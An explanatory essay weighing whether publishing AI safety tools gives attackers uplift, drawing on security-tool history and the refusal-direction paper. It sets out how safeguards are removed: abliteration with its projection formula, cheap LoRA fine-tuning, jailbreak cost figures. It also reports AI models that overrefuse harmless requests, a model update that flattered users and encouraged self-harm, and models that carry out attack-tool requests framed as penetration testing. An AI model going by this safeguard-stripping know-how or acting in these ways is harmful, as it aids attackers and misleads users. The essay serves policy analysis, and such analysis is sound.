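# Do open-source AI safety tools help attackers?

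## How to tell whether a published tool helps attackers

AI safety tools are programs and methods for testing AI models, studying how they work inside, and changing how they behave. Universities, nonprofit groups and AI companies publish many of them so that others can check and build on the results. People have also used some of these tools to make language models answer requests that the developers had trained them to refuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a break-in. Whether publishing a tool helped attackers or defenders more depends on what each could already do without it.

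### Refusal, and two ways around it

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it, including harmful passages. Developers then train the model further on examples of how it should respond, some of which show it declining dangerous requests. This second step, called refusal training, mostly changes what the model tends to say and leaves its knowledge in place, so attackers can benefit from getting around it. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Safeguards include refusal training, filters that screen questions and answers, and checks on who holds an account.

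The safeguards an attacker faces depend on who runs the model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a paid connection. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's parameters, or "weights", the billions of numbers set during training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind closed ones, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite estimates of six to twelve months.

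One way to get harmful output is a jailbreak, an input worded so that a model answers a request its safeguards should block. The attacker doesn't change the model itself. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open-weight models, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that constructing some of them requires access to the weights.

The other way is a weight-level attack, which removes safeguards by changing the model's parameters. An attacker can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of compliance, or use abliteration, which deletes from the weights an internal direction that largely governs refusal. The resulting model needs no cleverly worded prompts and runs on the attacker's own machine, where nobody monitors it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) reports that a few dozen training examples and a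 few minutes are enough to undo even fine-tuning methods that researchers designed to resist tampering.

The split between open and closed models isn't entirely clean, because many companies sell fine-tuning access to their closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned away the safeguards of both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2. But a company that sells fine-tuning can still inspect the training data and can stop selling access.

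### Four kinds of tool

An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on a set of test prompts and scores the answers. Developers use harnesses to test their safeguards before a release. A common result is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under an attack. An attacker can use the same number to track progress. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of hacking requests for checking whether models refuse the right ones, concedes that malicious users could test jailbreaks on it but considers this unlikely.

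An automatic optimizer tries many settings and keeps those that score best. Machine-learning engineers use optimizers for many kinds of tuning, and safety testers use them to find weaknesses faster than people can by hand. An optimizer needs a score to improve, and a harness supplies one, so the two together can search for an attack overnight without a person judging the attempts.

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers do this work because a model may behave well in every test and still have a hidden tendency to deceive. Researchers have detected planted tendencies of this kind in models' activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. The same kind of study can also locate the computations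 that make a model refuse requests.

Steering methods change a model's behavior while it runs. They usually add a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to the activations to push the model toward a trait such as honesty or away from one such as toxicity. This takes little compute because it requires no retraining. Barez and colleagues state that steering vectors can induce harmful behavior as easily as they suppress it.

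A harness only measures and an interpretability study only explains, but both can help attackers when combined with optimizers and steering. Someone can take the location of refusal from an interpretability paper, suppress it by steering or by editing the weights, score the result with a harness, and use an optimizer for the fine adjustments. A new tool should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the tools already available.

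### Uplift

Uplift is the difference a tool makes to an attacker, compared with the best alternative already available:

uplift = attacker's cost with the best existing alternative − attacker's cost with the new tool

The idea comes from the "marginal risk" of Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* what risk open models add beyond that already posed by closed models and older technology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such a baseline.

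The "best existing alternative" to a tool has to include other models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) measured what it cost in July 2026 to find a jailbreak that works on most requests in some dangerous subject. Its random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who is refused by one model can try another. So a tool that defeats a well-guarded model gives little uplift if a poorly guarded one could do the same job, but a lot if only the well-guarded model is capable enough.

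Other people define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the definitions: for the research institute RAND, uplift is any gain in human performance from access to AI; the UK AI Security Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world; OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, has meant improvement from one model version to the next. These definitions mostly concern what a model does for a person, whereas the subtraction above concerns what a tool does for somebody who wants to get past the model's safeguards. It doesn't measure whether the model's answer is useful, and a model stripped of its safeguards doesn't help an attacker if the recipe it gives is wrong. *CyberDualEval* scores usefulness by estimating how much of the remaining effort toward an actual attack a response would save.

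The resources an attacker needs should also be considered separately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is hard to measure until one specifies the actor, the motives and the resources. For attacks on safeguards, the resources are mainly skill, data, computing and time. Data means the examples or test prompts that a method needs, and computing usually means rented processors. An attacker can buy both, and can more or less buy time. Skill is harder to buy in small amounts, so a person who lacks it has to learn it or find a willing expert. Skill also makes a large difference to the results. On Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues found 63 such jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts and 385 in 500 attempts that experts had put together.

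### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out, and fine-tuning is the established way to remove its safeguards. Then someone publishes a tool that automates the removal.

| | Fine-tuning by hand | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | has trained models before | can follow an installation guide |
| Data | $20 | $0 |
| Computing | $40 | $45 |
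| Time | 10 hours | 2 hours |

For an expert, the uplift is $60 − $45 = $15, plus eight hours. That is close to nothing, so an evaluator who looked only at experts would conclude that the tool is harmless.

Suppose 10,000 people want this model stripped. Of these, 300 have the skill to fine-tune it, and 6,000, including those 300, can follow an installation guide. Without the tool, the other 5,700 would have had to pay an expert $1,500 on top of the $60 in expenses, and most of them would never have found a willing expert. Their uplift is $1,560 − $45 = $1,515 each, a hundred times the expert's. The tool reduces expenses by only $15, but twenty times as many people can now do the job.

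If one of those people puts the stripped copy online, the best existing alternative becomes a free download. The tool's uplift then drops below zero for everyone, because it takes $45 and two hours to make something they could download for nothing. Such downloads exist. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A stripping tool therefore gives uplift mainly on models that nobody has stripped and shared yet, which in practice means new releases and obscure ones. But with 6,000 people able to do the job, somebody will probably upload a copy sooner than if only 300 could, and that upload also serves the remaining 4,000 who could not have followed the guide.

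The same subtraction shows what defenders save. Suppose the model's developer used to pay the same $1,560 for each test of whether its refusal training survives an attack. With the tool, a test costs $45, so the developer can afford to test every draft of the model. Defenders need this kind of testing. The UK AI Security Institute counts audits with full access to the weights among the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, and wants them to include deliberate attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away. But cheaper tests protect people only if someone acts on the results, for example by training the model differently or keeping the weights private.

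### When publication favors offense

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, gives a general account of this balance and applies it to AI research. The account starts with what would happen without publication. To the extent that attackers already know a technique, or would discover it independently or hear of it from each other, publishing it does not help them. Likewise, defenders gain little from a paper on a flaw they have already found.

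The next factor is how well each side can absorb the knowledge and apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to use a publication but not so capable that they could have managed without it. Who falls in this zone depends on the form of the publication. A mathematical description helps people who can turn mathematics into software, while a finished program helps "script kiddies", hackers' slang for people who run other people's code without understanding it. The 5,700 newcomers in the example are in the zone because the inventor published the tool as a program. Most of them could not have used the idea alone.

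The last part of the account covers whether an effective countermeasure exists, whether publication will lead more people to look for one, and how hard it is to get the countermeasure to everyone who needs it. For flaws in ordinary software the answers are often encouraging, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing such flaws often favors defense. But they warn that AI researchers adopted this conclusion from computer security without checking whether the same conditions hold in AI.

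*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, supports open safety tools by citing a statement from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that security professionals generally think open tools help defenders more than they help adversaries, many of whom would get hold of them anyway. This addresses what attackers would have had without publication, but it doesn't establish that AI defenders have a fix to apply.

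Authors' reasons for publishing often have a similar gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tests the filters that screen prompts, defends publication on the grounds that sophisticated attackers probably use similar techniques already and that defenders need the information. The first reason covers only sophisticated attackers, who had the least to gain, and leaves out unsophisticated ones. The second is stronger here because whoever runs a filter can retrain it.

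### Hobbhahn's case for interpretability

In *The defender's advantage of interpretability* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn argues that much interpretability research favors defenders by its nature. He borrows the distinction from biosecurity. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to study defenses create a certain threat and may not get a vaccine out of it. Better ventilation, or a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, protects people without giving an attacker anything.

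Hobbhahn thinks interpretability helps safety more than it helps capabilities. A good tool for reading a network improves safety at once, since people can act on what they see and switch off a dangerous model, while anyone who wants a more capable model still has to do the work of improving one. Researchers can use the tools on weak models and during training, so they don't have to build or deploy anything dangerous first. Insights tend to carry over from one type of network to another. Automated tools might be fast enough to catch dangerous developments during training, though he is unsure of that. He also considers interpretability close to necessary for making AI safe, while people who want more capability can get a long way by trial and error.

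Hobbhahn thinks that understanding one specific phenomenon very well, unlike developing general methods, may give defenders almost no advantage. He also worries about findings that show how to make a system better without showing why it got better. His example of a possible risk was Neel Nanda's analysis of how small networks suddenly learn to generalize, though he thought it was right to publish it. A commenter on the post called it the kind of interpretability work least likely to advance capabilities. Hobbhahn suggests sharing risky results with a select group.

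The "offense" in this argument is faster progress in AI capabilities. If the offense is instead someone stripping safeguards, several of the argument's reasons favor the attacker. An attacker who learns where refusal is located in a network can also act on it immediately, and if the insight carries over to other networks, the attack may too. A finding about refusal is also knowledge of one specific phenomenon, which Hobbhahn himself treats as an exception to his argument. Peter Park objected in a comment on the essay that the answer differs from tool to tool. His main fear was a superintelligent AI that reads about the tools online, but his objection also applies to human attackers.

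Four years later, Barez and colleagues call interpretability methods inherently dual-use but oppose restricting the research, because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They still want researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior, and to withhold some. They are also less sure than Hobbhahn of the benefit, and call it a largely untested assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer. For example, steering vectors often lose their effect on inputs unlike those used to build them. This hurts defenders more than attackers, because a safeguard has to work on whatever users type, while an attacker running their own copy of the model can adjust the vector and try again.

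### Why released weights cannot be patched

Barez and colleagues also advise authors who find a flaw in a deployed model to work with its developer on a fix before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is most useful when the developer can deliver the fix.

The developer of a hosted model can change the model or its filters on its own servers, and every user gets the new version with the next request. It can also close accounts or go back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that outside testers found to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. Such patching is imperfect. Timm and colleagues expect jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, since providers patch the ones that circulate widely, but the mechanism behind a jailbreak often still works when the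 jailbreak is reworded.

OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The company can publish a safer successor or take the files down, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks either step can slow the model's spread. Neither step affects copies people have already downloaded. Filters released with the weights don't help much against attackers, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

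The comparison with ordinary software fails because attackers can run their own copy of a flawed open-weight model. Someone whose web browser has a security hole is at risk and wants the update, but someone who runs a model in order to misuse it has every reason to keep the old version.

Developers therefore have to defend an open-weight model mostly before release. The most promising method so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that attackers can extract less from the model. The UK AI Security Institute, with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defenses added after training. Casper and colleagues report more mixed results across studies. Filtering seems to work for whole scientific domains but poorly for simple tendencies such as refusal. It also protects only models that developers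 have yet to train, whereas attackers can use a new weight-level attack on open-weight models already in circulation. The remaining defenses for those models are outside the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists one for biological attacks, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which works whether or not a chatbot refused to help the customer.

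## Public hacking tools in computer security

Penetration testers break into computer systems at the owner's request to find weak points before criminals do. They need much the same software as criminals. Testers and researchers have published a good deal of this software since the 1990s, and security professionals have argued about the practice the whole time.

### SATAN

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, a free program that examined the computers on a network from outside and listed their security problems. According to their *What SATAN Is* (1995), the program reported each problem without exploiting it and included a tutorial on what it could lead to and how to fix it.

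Nothing restricted the program to its user's own network. The British newspaper The Independent reported that an industry paper had compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Gallivan reported in *InternetWorld DIARY* that Farmer lost a job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics when the project became known.

The two authors tried to give defenders a head start. *Summary*, a post on a mailing list for administrators of Sun computers, reproduces their schedule: selected expert sites would get the program on February 24, selected major sites on March 15, when documentation would also become public, and everyone else on April 5. The CERT Coordination Center, an emergency response team for the internet, examined a pre-release version and issued an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the public release. The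 Daily Pennsylvanian (1995) reported that administrators at the University of Pennsylvania planned to start scanning the campus network on the morning of the release to stay ahead of hackers.

Two days after SATAN's release, Christopher Klaus, who made a competing scanner, mocked the panic in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995), a message to two security mailing lists. He said the expected hordes of hackers had not appeared, and he doubted that many would ever use SATAN, partly because it was so big that loading its demonstration data crashed a machine with 16 megabytes of memory. A competitor's judgment after two days is weak evidence, since a careful intruder could have used SATAN in that time without anybody noticing.

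A better reason for calm came from a participant in a discussion on Bugtraq, one of those lists, who pointed out that crackers had their own tools and that programs open to the same abuse had been on the internet long before SATAN. SATAN therefore added almost nothing for people who already had such programs. This argument doesn't cover the novices whom the newspapers worried about, but they still had to know how to exploit the weaknesses SATAN listed, whereas administrators also got instructions for repairing them.

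### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Later tools did more than produce a list. HD Moore's open-source Metasploit collects exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a particular flaw, and lets the user choose one and run it against a target. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, is mainly for use after a break-in. It gives a tester remote control of the compromised machines through a command-and-control server, so a company can learn whether its staff would notice an intruder.

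Attackers use both Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. Recorded Future (2021), a company that tracks hacking groups, searched the internet for command-and-control servers in 2020 and counted 1,441 for Cobalt Strike and 1,122 for Metasploit. Servers running unaltered copies of Cobalt Strike made up 13.5 percent of all the servers it identified. It recognized these copies by traces, such as a ready-made security certificate, that the program leaves unless somebody changes the default settings.

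This method can overcount criminals' servers, because a hired tester's server may have the same certificate, and undercount them, because it may miss criminals who change the defaults. Recorded Future found 393 Cobalt Strike servers that the usual detection methods miss, and believed it was still seeing only part of the tool's use.

Cobalt Strike is useful evidence on whether selling a dangerous tool is safer than giving it away. Its code is closed and users are supposed to pay. Recorded Future cites findings by the consultancy PwC and the security company BlackBerry that most of the Cobalt Strike deployments they could examine ran on cracked or trial copies. Price and licensing clearly did not keep the tool from criminals as a group. They may have kept it from some, but a count of deployments can't include people who tried to get a copy and failed.

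### What Intezer's map measured

In 2020, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer announced a conference talk about public offensive tools. The abstract, *The OST map*, noted that little research supported either side of the argument about publishing them. Litvak set out to find which hacking groups used the tools.

The study covered 129 open-source tools, as Information Security Buzz (2020) reported. The researchers made a fingerprint of distinctive elements in a tool's code and searched for it in a database of millions of malware samples. For 29 tools written as scripts, they relied on security companies' existing reports, according to PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*. The users they found ranged from low-end malware gangs to elite financial criminals and state hackers. Some groups particularly favored published code for hiding inside another program, gaining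 administrator rights, and moving from one computer to the next.

Intezer (2020) also reviewed thousands of reports on hacking groups dating back to 2015 and found that references to open-source tools were steadily rising. According to Intezer, unsophisticated groups use public tools because they do no research and development of their own, while advanced groups use them to save resources for other parts of an operation.

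A match in the malware database is good evidence that a group used published code, but it doesn't show that the group needed it. If a state agency copies a free routine that its own programmers could have written in a week, the code saves it a week of work. A gang with no programmers might copy the same routine and carry out an attack it could not have attempted otherwise. Both cases appear on the map as one group using one tool.

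The rising number of references also has several possible explanations. Attackers may have come to depend more on public tools, researchers may have published more of them, or analysts may have become better at recognizing them. Measuring the effect of publication would require knowing what the same groups would have done if the tools had stayed private. The fingerprints miss any group that read a tool's code, learned the technique and wrote its own version, so the map may understate how much attackers learned.

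Attackers who use public code are easier to detect. Litvak could search for these tools because anyone can study their code, and defenders can write detection rules from it. A group that builds its own tool in secret avoids this, at least until somebody finds a sample.

### Full disclosure and its critics

Litvak's *VB2020* (2020) describes two positions on publishing hacking tools. People on the defensive side tend to say that free tools arm adversaries and spare them from having to develop their own. Supporters of publication answer that new researchers learn from the tools, and that defenders can use them to test their own systems and prepare for new techniques.

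There is a similar argument about publishing security flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor gets time to fix a flaw before the details are published. Under full disclosure, whoever finds the flaw publishes all the details immediately, and the vendor has to hurry because attackers can read them too. Advocates of full disclosure say that vendors don't fix flaws unless they are under pressure.

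Recent events involving PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use, partly support them. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, turned two of them into working exploits. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, then prepared patches.

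A working exploit got a result that a bug report had not, but Calif didn't have to publish the exploit. It showed its findings to the foundation privately, and months of coordinated disclosure followed. The largest web hosts were to get the fix before its public release on October 21. The case supports building exploits more than publishing them. A case in which a vendor ignored even a working exploit would better support full disclosure.

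The usual objection to both kinds of disclosure is that a patch protects only the systems whose owners install it. In 2025 Citrix disclosed flaws in NetScaler, a product that companies use to manage network traffic and remote access. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* cites counts by the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems. Its count of systems exposed to one of these flaws fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in a week, a fast drop that still left thousands of targets. Nine days after the PHP patch, Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers were still without it.

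### The attacks on PHP

The two PHP flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on somebody else's web server. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon's honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, detected a first attempt on October 17, four days before the patch. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew of the flaws. Whittaker suggests that either the details were stolen or the attacker discovered the flaws independently.

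New exploit code was published within hours of the patch, and attackers tried it on Amazon's decoys almost immediately. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and millions by late that evening. Wright (2026) mentions in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that some businesses and governments around the world took their websites offline while they installed the fix.

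These are counts of attempts, and for several days hardly any seem to have worked. The company behind Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites, had blocked more than 74,000 attempts by October 22 and knew of no break-in among the more than five million sites it protects. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26 the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Adel Karimi, at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers, but had configured these servers to make the attack easy.

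Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, treats Karimi's recordings as apparently the first confirmed success. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, published a day later, Corvin (2026) reported real damage: 24 compromised firewalls, targets in four countries and a breach of a network with links to the US government. Corvin attributed the attacks to hackers with links to China.

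The jump in Cloudflare's numbers suggests that publication probably brought attacks forward, but it is unclear which publication was responsible. The patch, the news coverage and the public exploits all appeared within a few hours of each other. A patch is also a disclosure, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what the maintainers changed.

The rfxn field notes on attacks against cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, have the same difficulty. They record 17 days of quiet probing, then the vendor's disclosure, then a 72-hour surge after somebody published exploit code. This all happened between April 11 and May 2, 2026, so the disclosure and the exploit code can only have been a day or two apart.

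A simple comparison of flaws with and without public exploits wouldn't settle the matter either. Researchers prefer to write exploits for serious, widespread flaws, and attackers prefer the same ones, so flaws with public exploits would attract more attacks even if nobody used the published code. A fair comparison would need flaws of similar severity and reach in both groups, and would have to follow them from the day of the patch.

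The PHP case suggests that the quality of published code matters. Whittaker thinks the difficulty of exploiting the two flaws held back most attackers. Meanwhile, the security firm Trail of Bits kept private an exploit that its chief executive called "production-grade" and said worked against ordinary server configurations. Denis Calderone, a security executive, told SC Media UK that he expected "a much bigger mess" if somebody turned such an exploit against standard WordPress sites. Keeping the exploit private may have protected many people who were slow to patch, though nobody can say how soon criminals would have managed to use it had it been published.

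*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers' next set of critical patches, in November, included one for an incomplete PHP2Shell fix.

### AI penetration-testing tools

A person using Metasploit still has to choose the exploit, read the results and decide what to do next. In 2025 and 2026, developers published tools that let a language model make these decisions.

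In 2025, security researcher Muhammad Osama released HexStrike-AI, an open-source tool that can direct more than 150 specialized AI agents and is meant for testing one's own defenses. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that within hours of its release, people on dark-web forums were discussing how to use it on newly disclosed Citrix flaws. According to The Hacker News (2025), some claimed to have exploited the flaws with it and offered apparently vulnerable systems to other criminals. These claims show that criminals were interested in the tool, but they are weak evidence that it worked, because the people making them had something to sell.

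Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker did this using CyberStrikeAI, which a developer in China had published in November 2025. The underlying evidence, in Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, concerns only one server, which Amazon had linked to the campaign. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, found that this server identified itself as running CyberStrikeAI and had exchanged traffic with FortiGate devices. So the attacker very likely had the tool, but it is unclear how many of the break-ins depended on it.

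Many attackers probably didn't need such elaborate tools. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* describes an attacker who got in through weak or reused passwords on devices that didn't require a second form of identification. The attacker used several commercial AI services to plan the work and write scripts, and reached a scale that would normally take a larger group, but struggled wherever owners had installed patches and enforced access controls. This fits a CISA review, summarized by the security training organization SANS, which found that most compromises come from preventable failures in basic security.

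The best-documented tool of this kind is ARTEX, which appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. It turns a goal in ordinary language into commands and runs them with little human involvement. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) states that attackers have used it since at least August, and that in some intrusions they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. In South Korea, attackers took about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. Another intrusion, at the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup, gave attackers a way into more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

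The FBI also writes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. If so, it helps the least skilled attackers most. The two campaigns are not good examples of this, however, because Arete attributes both to organized groups. It attributes the ConnectWise intrusion to Storm-0940, which also ran a global espionage campaign, and the South Korean attacks to Storm-3358. Such groups probably gained speed and scale. The FBI's alert doesn't compare what they could do with ARTEX to what they could do with their older tools.

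Defenders can also run ARTEX on their own networks, which its developer gave as its purpose, so it is hard to say how many of its users are criminals. The FBI cites more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November, and Arete was tracking about 4,100 addresses that might host the program, but neither count distinguishes attackers from testers. Arete adds that ARTEX's rapid account creation and repeated probing can set off alarms, but that it works so fast that defenders have little time to respond.

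Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer of ARTEX took the code down on October 8, after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for the crimes. By then other people had their own copies and modified versions, and there was a commercial edition. Six weeks later, for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people still offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it.

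ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so each user has to connect one. On the attackers' installations that analysts examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. The FBI attributes their popularity to capability, low cost and a lack of visible safeguards once the user describes the job as penetration testing. Such a tool is therefore only as useful as the most capable model that will carry out its requests, and anything that makes a better model comply also improves the tool.

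### What carries over to AI models

Developers of AI safety tools will probably have the same trouble withdrawing them that ARTEX's developer had. Once other people have copied a program for removing refusals, deleting the original does little. Charging for the program or limiting who gets it may delay its spread, but Cobalt Strike was cracked despite such limits, so the delay may not last long.

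SATAN identified weaknesses for novices, Metasploit supplied working exploits, and ARTEX takes over much of the decision-making, so each requires less of its user than the one before. In AI, the closest equivalent to ARTEX is a program that removes a model's refusals without further help from the user. Its download counts will have the same weakness as Intezer's map, because they don't show which users needed the tool and which only used it to save time.

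Misuse is harder to detect with AI models than with Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future could find Cobalt Strike servers because they have to be reachable over the internet. A person can run a model with its safeguards removed on a private computer without making it reachable, and the text it produces has no equivalent of the default certificate that helps identify Cobalt Strike servers.

The largest difference is that developers can usually patch software but not released weights. PHP's maintainers needed two attempts to fix the flaw, and many site owners were slow to install the fix, but each owner who did left attackers with one fewer target.

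## The refusal-direction paper and abliteration

Unlike Metasploit and ARTEX, which were built as attack tools for testers, abliteration grew out of research into how language models work. In the winter of 2023–24, researchers in an AI safety training program were looking for the parts of a chat model that make it refuse harmful requests. They hoped to find a circuit, a set of components that work together, but found only a rough outline of one. One of them, Andy Arditi, then tried something simpler.

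In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, refusal depended mostly on one direction in the activations. Deleting that direction stopped the model from refusing, and a small edit to the weights made the deletion permanent.

### One direction in the activations

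A model's activations for each piece of text form a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers already knew that many concepts, such as truth, sentiment and humor, correspond to directions in this space.

To find the direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

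r = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

Averaging washes out most of what distinguishes one request from another, such as its topic, and keeps what the requests in a group have in common. Dividing r by its own length gives a direction of length one, written r̂. To remove this direction from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

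The dot product x · r̂, found by multiplying the two vectors' matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far x extends along r̂. The new activation x′ doesn't extend along r̂ and matches x in every direction at right angles to r̂.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, and the average activation was (7, 1) for harmful requests and (4, −3) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request produces the activation x = (11, −2). Its dot product with r̂ is 11 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 5, so the formula subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves (8, −6). The dot product of (8, −6) with r̂ is zero, the same as for the harmless average. The activation no longer marks the request as harmful along r̂, but it keeps the other information about the request, so the model can still answer it.

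Adding r has the opposite effect. In the example, it moves the harmless average, (4, −3), to the harmful average, (7, 1). When the researchers did this to the real models, the models began refusing ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the direction causes refusal and doesn't merely accompany it, but what it represents is less certain. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience and allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger", which would then lead the model to refuse.

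One can do the subtraction while the model runs, or edit the weights once so that no part of the model can write anything along r̂. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but the edited weights are an ordinary model file that people can copy and share. Hobbyists came to call this weight edit abliteration.

### How well it worked

Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark with an automatic judge. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column gives the best result among jailbreaks that an attacker has to work out separately for each request.

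| Model | No attack | Weight edit, default system prompt | Weight edit, no system prompt | Best request-by-request jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 54.5 |

On the two smaller Qwen models, a single edit did about as well as jailbreaks tailored to each request. On Llama-2, it did worse than those jailbreaks as long as the system prompt was in place. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request, and Llama-2's default one contains explicit safety guidelines. HarmBench's rules require the default prompt, which makes sense for testing a hosted model whose users can't change it. But someone who has the weights can leave it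 out, so the figures without it are a better guide to what an attacker could do. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the content of the prompts may not fully explain the difference between the families, because Llama-2 models may respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general.

The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points, and scores on grade-school mathematics changed by −0.7 to +1.5. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

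An abliterated model is still only as capable as the original. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which reviews this literature, cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### The cost of fine-tuning

Weight-level attacks existed before abliteration. In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish published *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They trained Llama 2-Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, using LoRA, which adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On their own benchmark of 783 harmful questions, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 and the fine-tuned one refused 5. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on two tests of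 general ability. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data.

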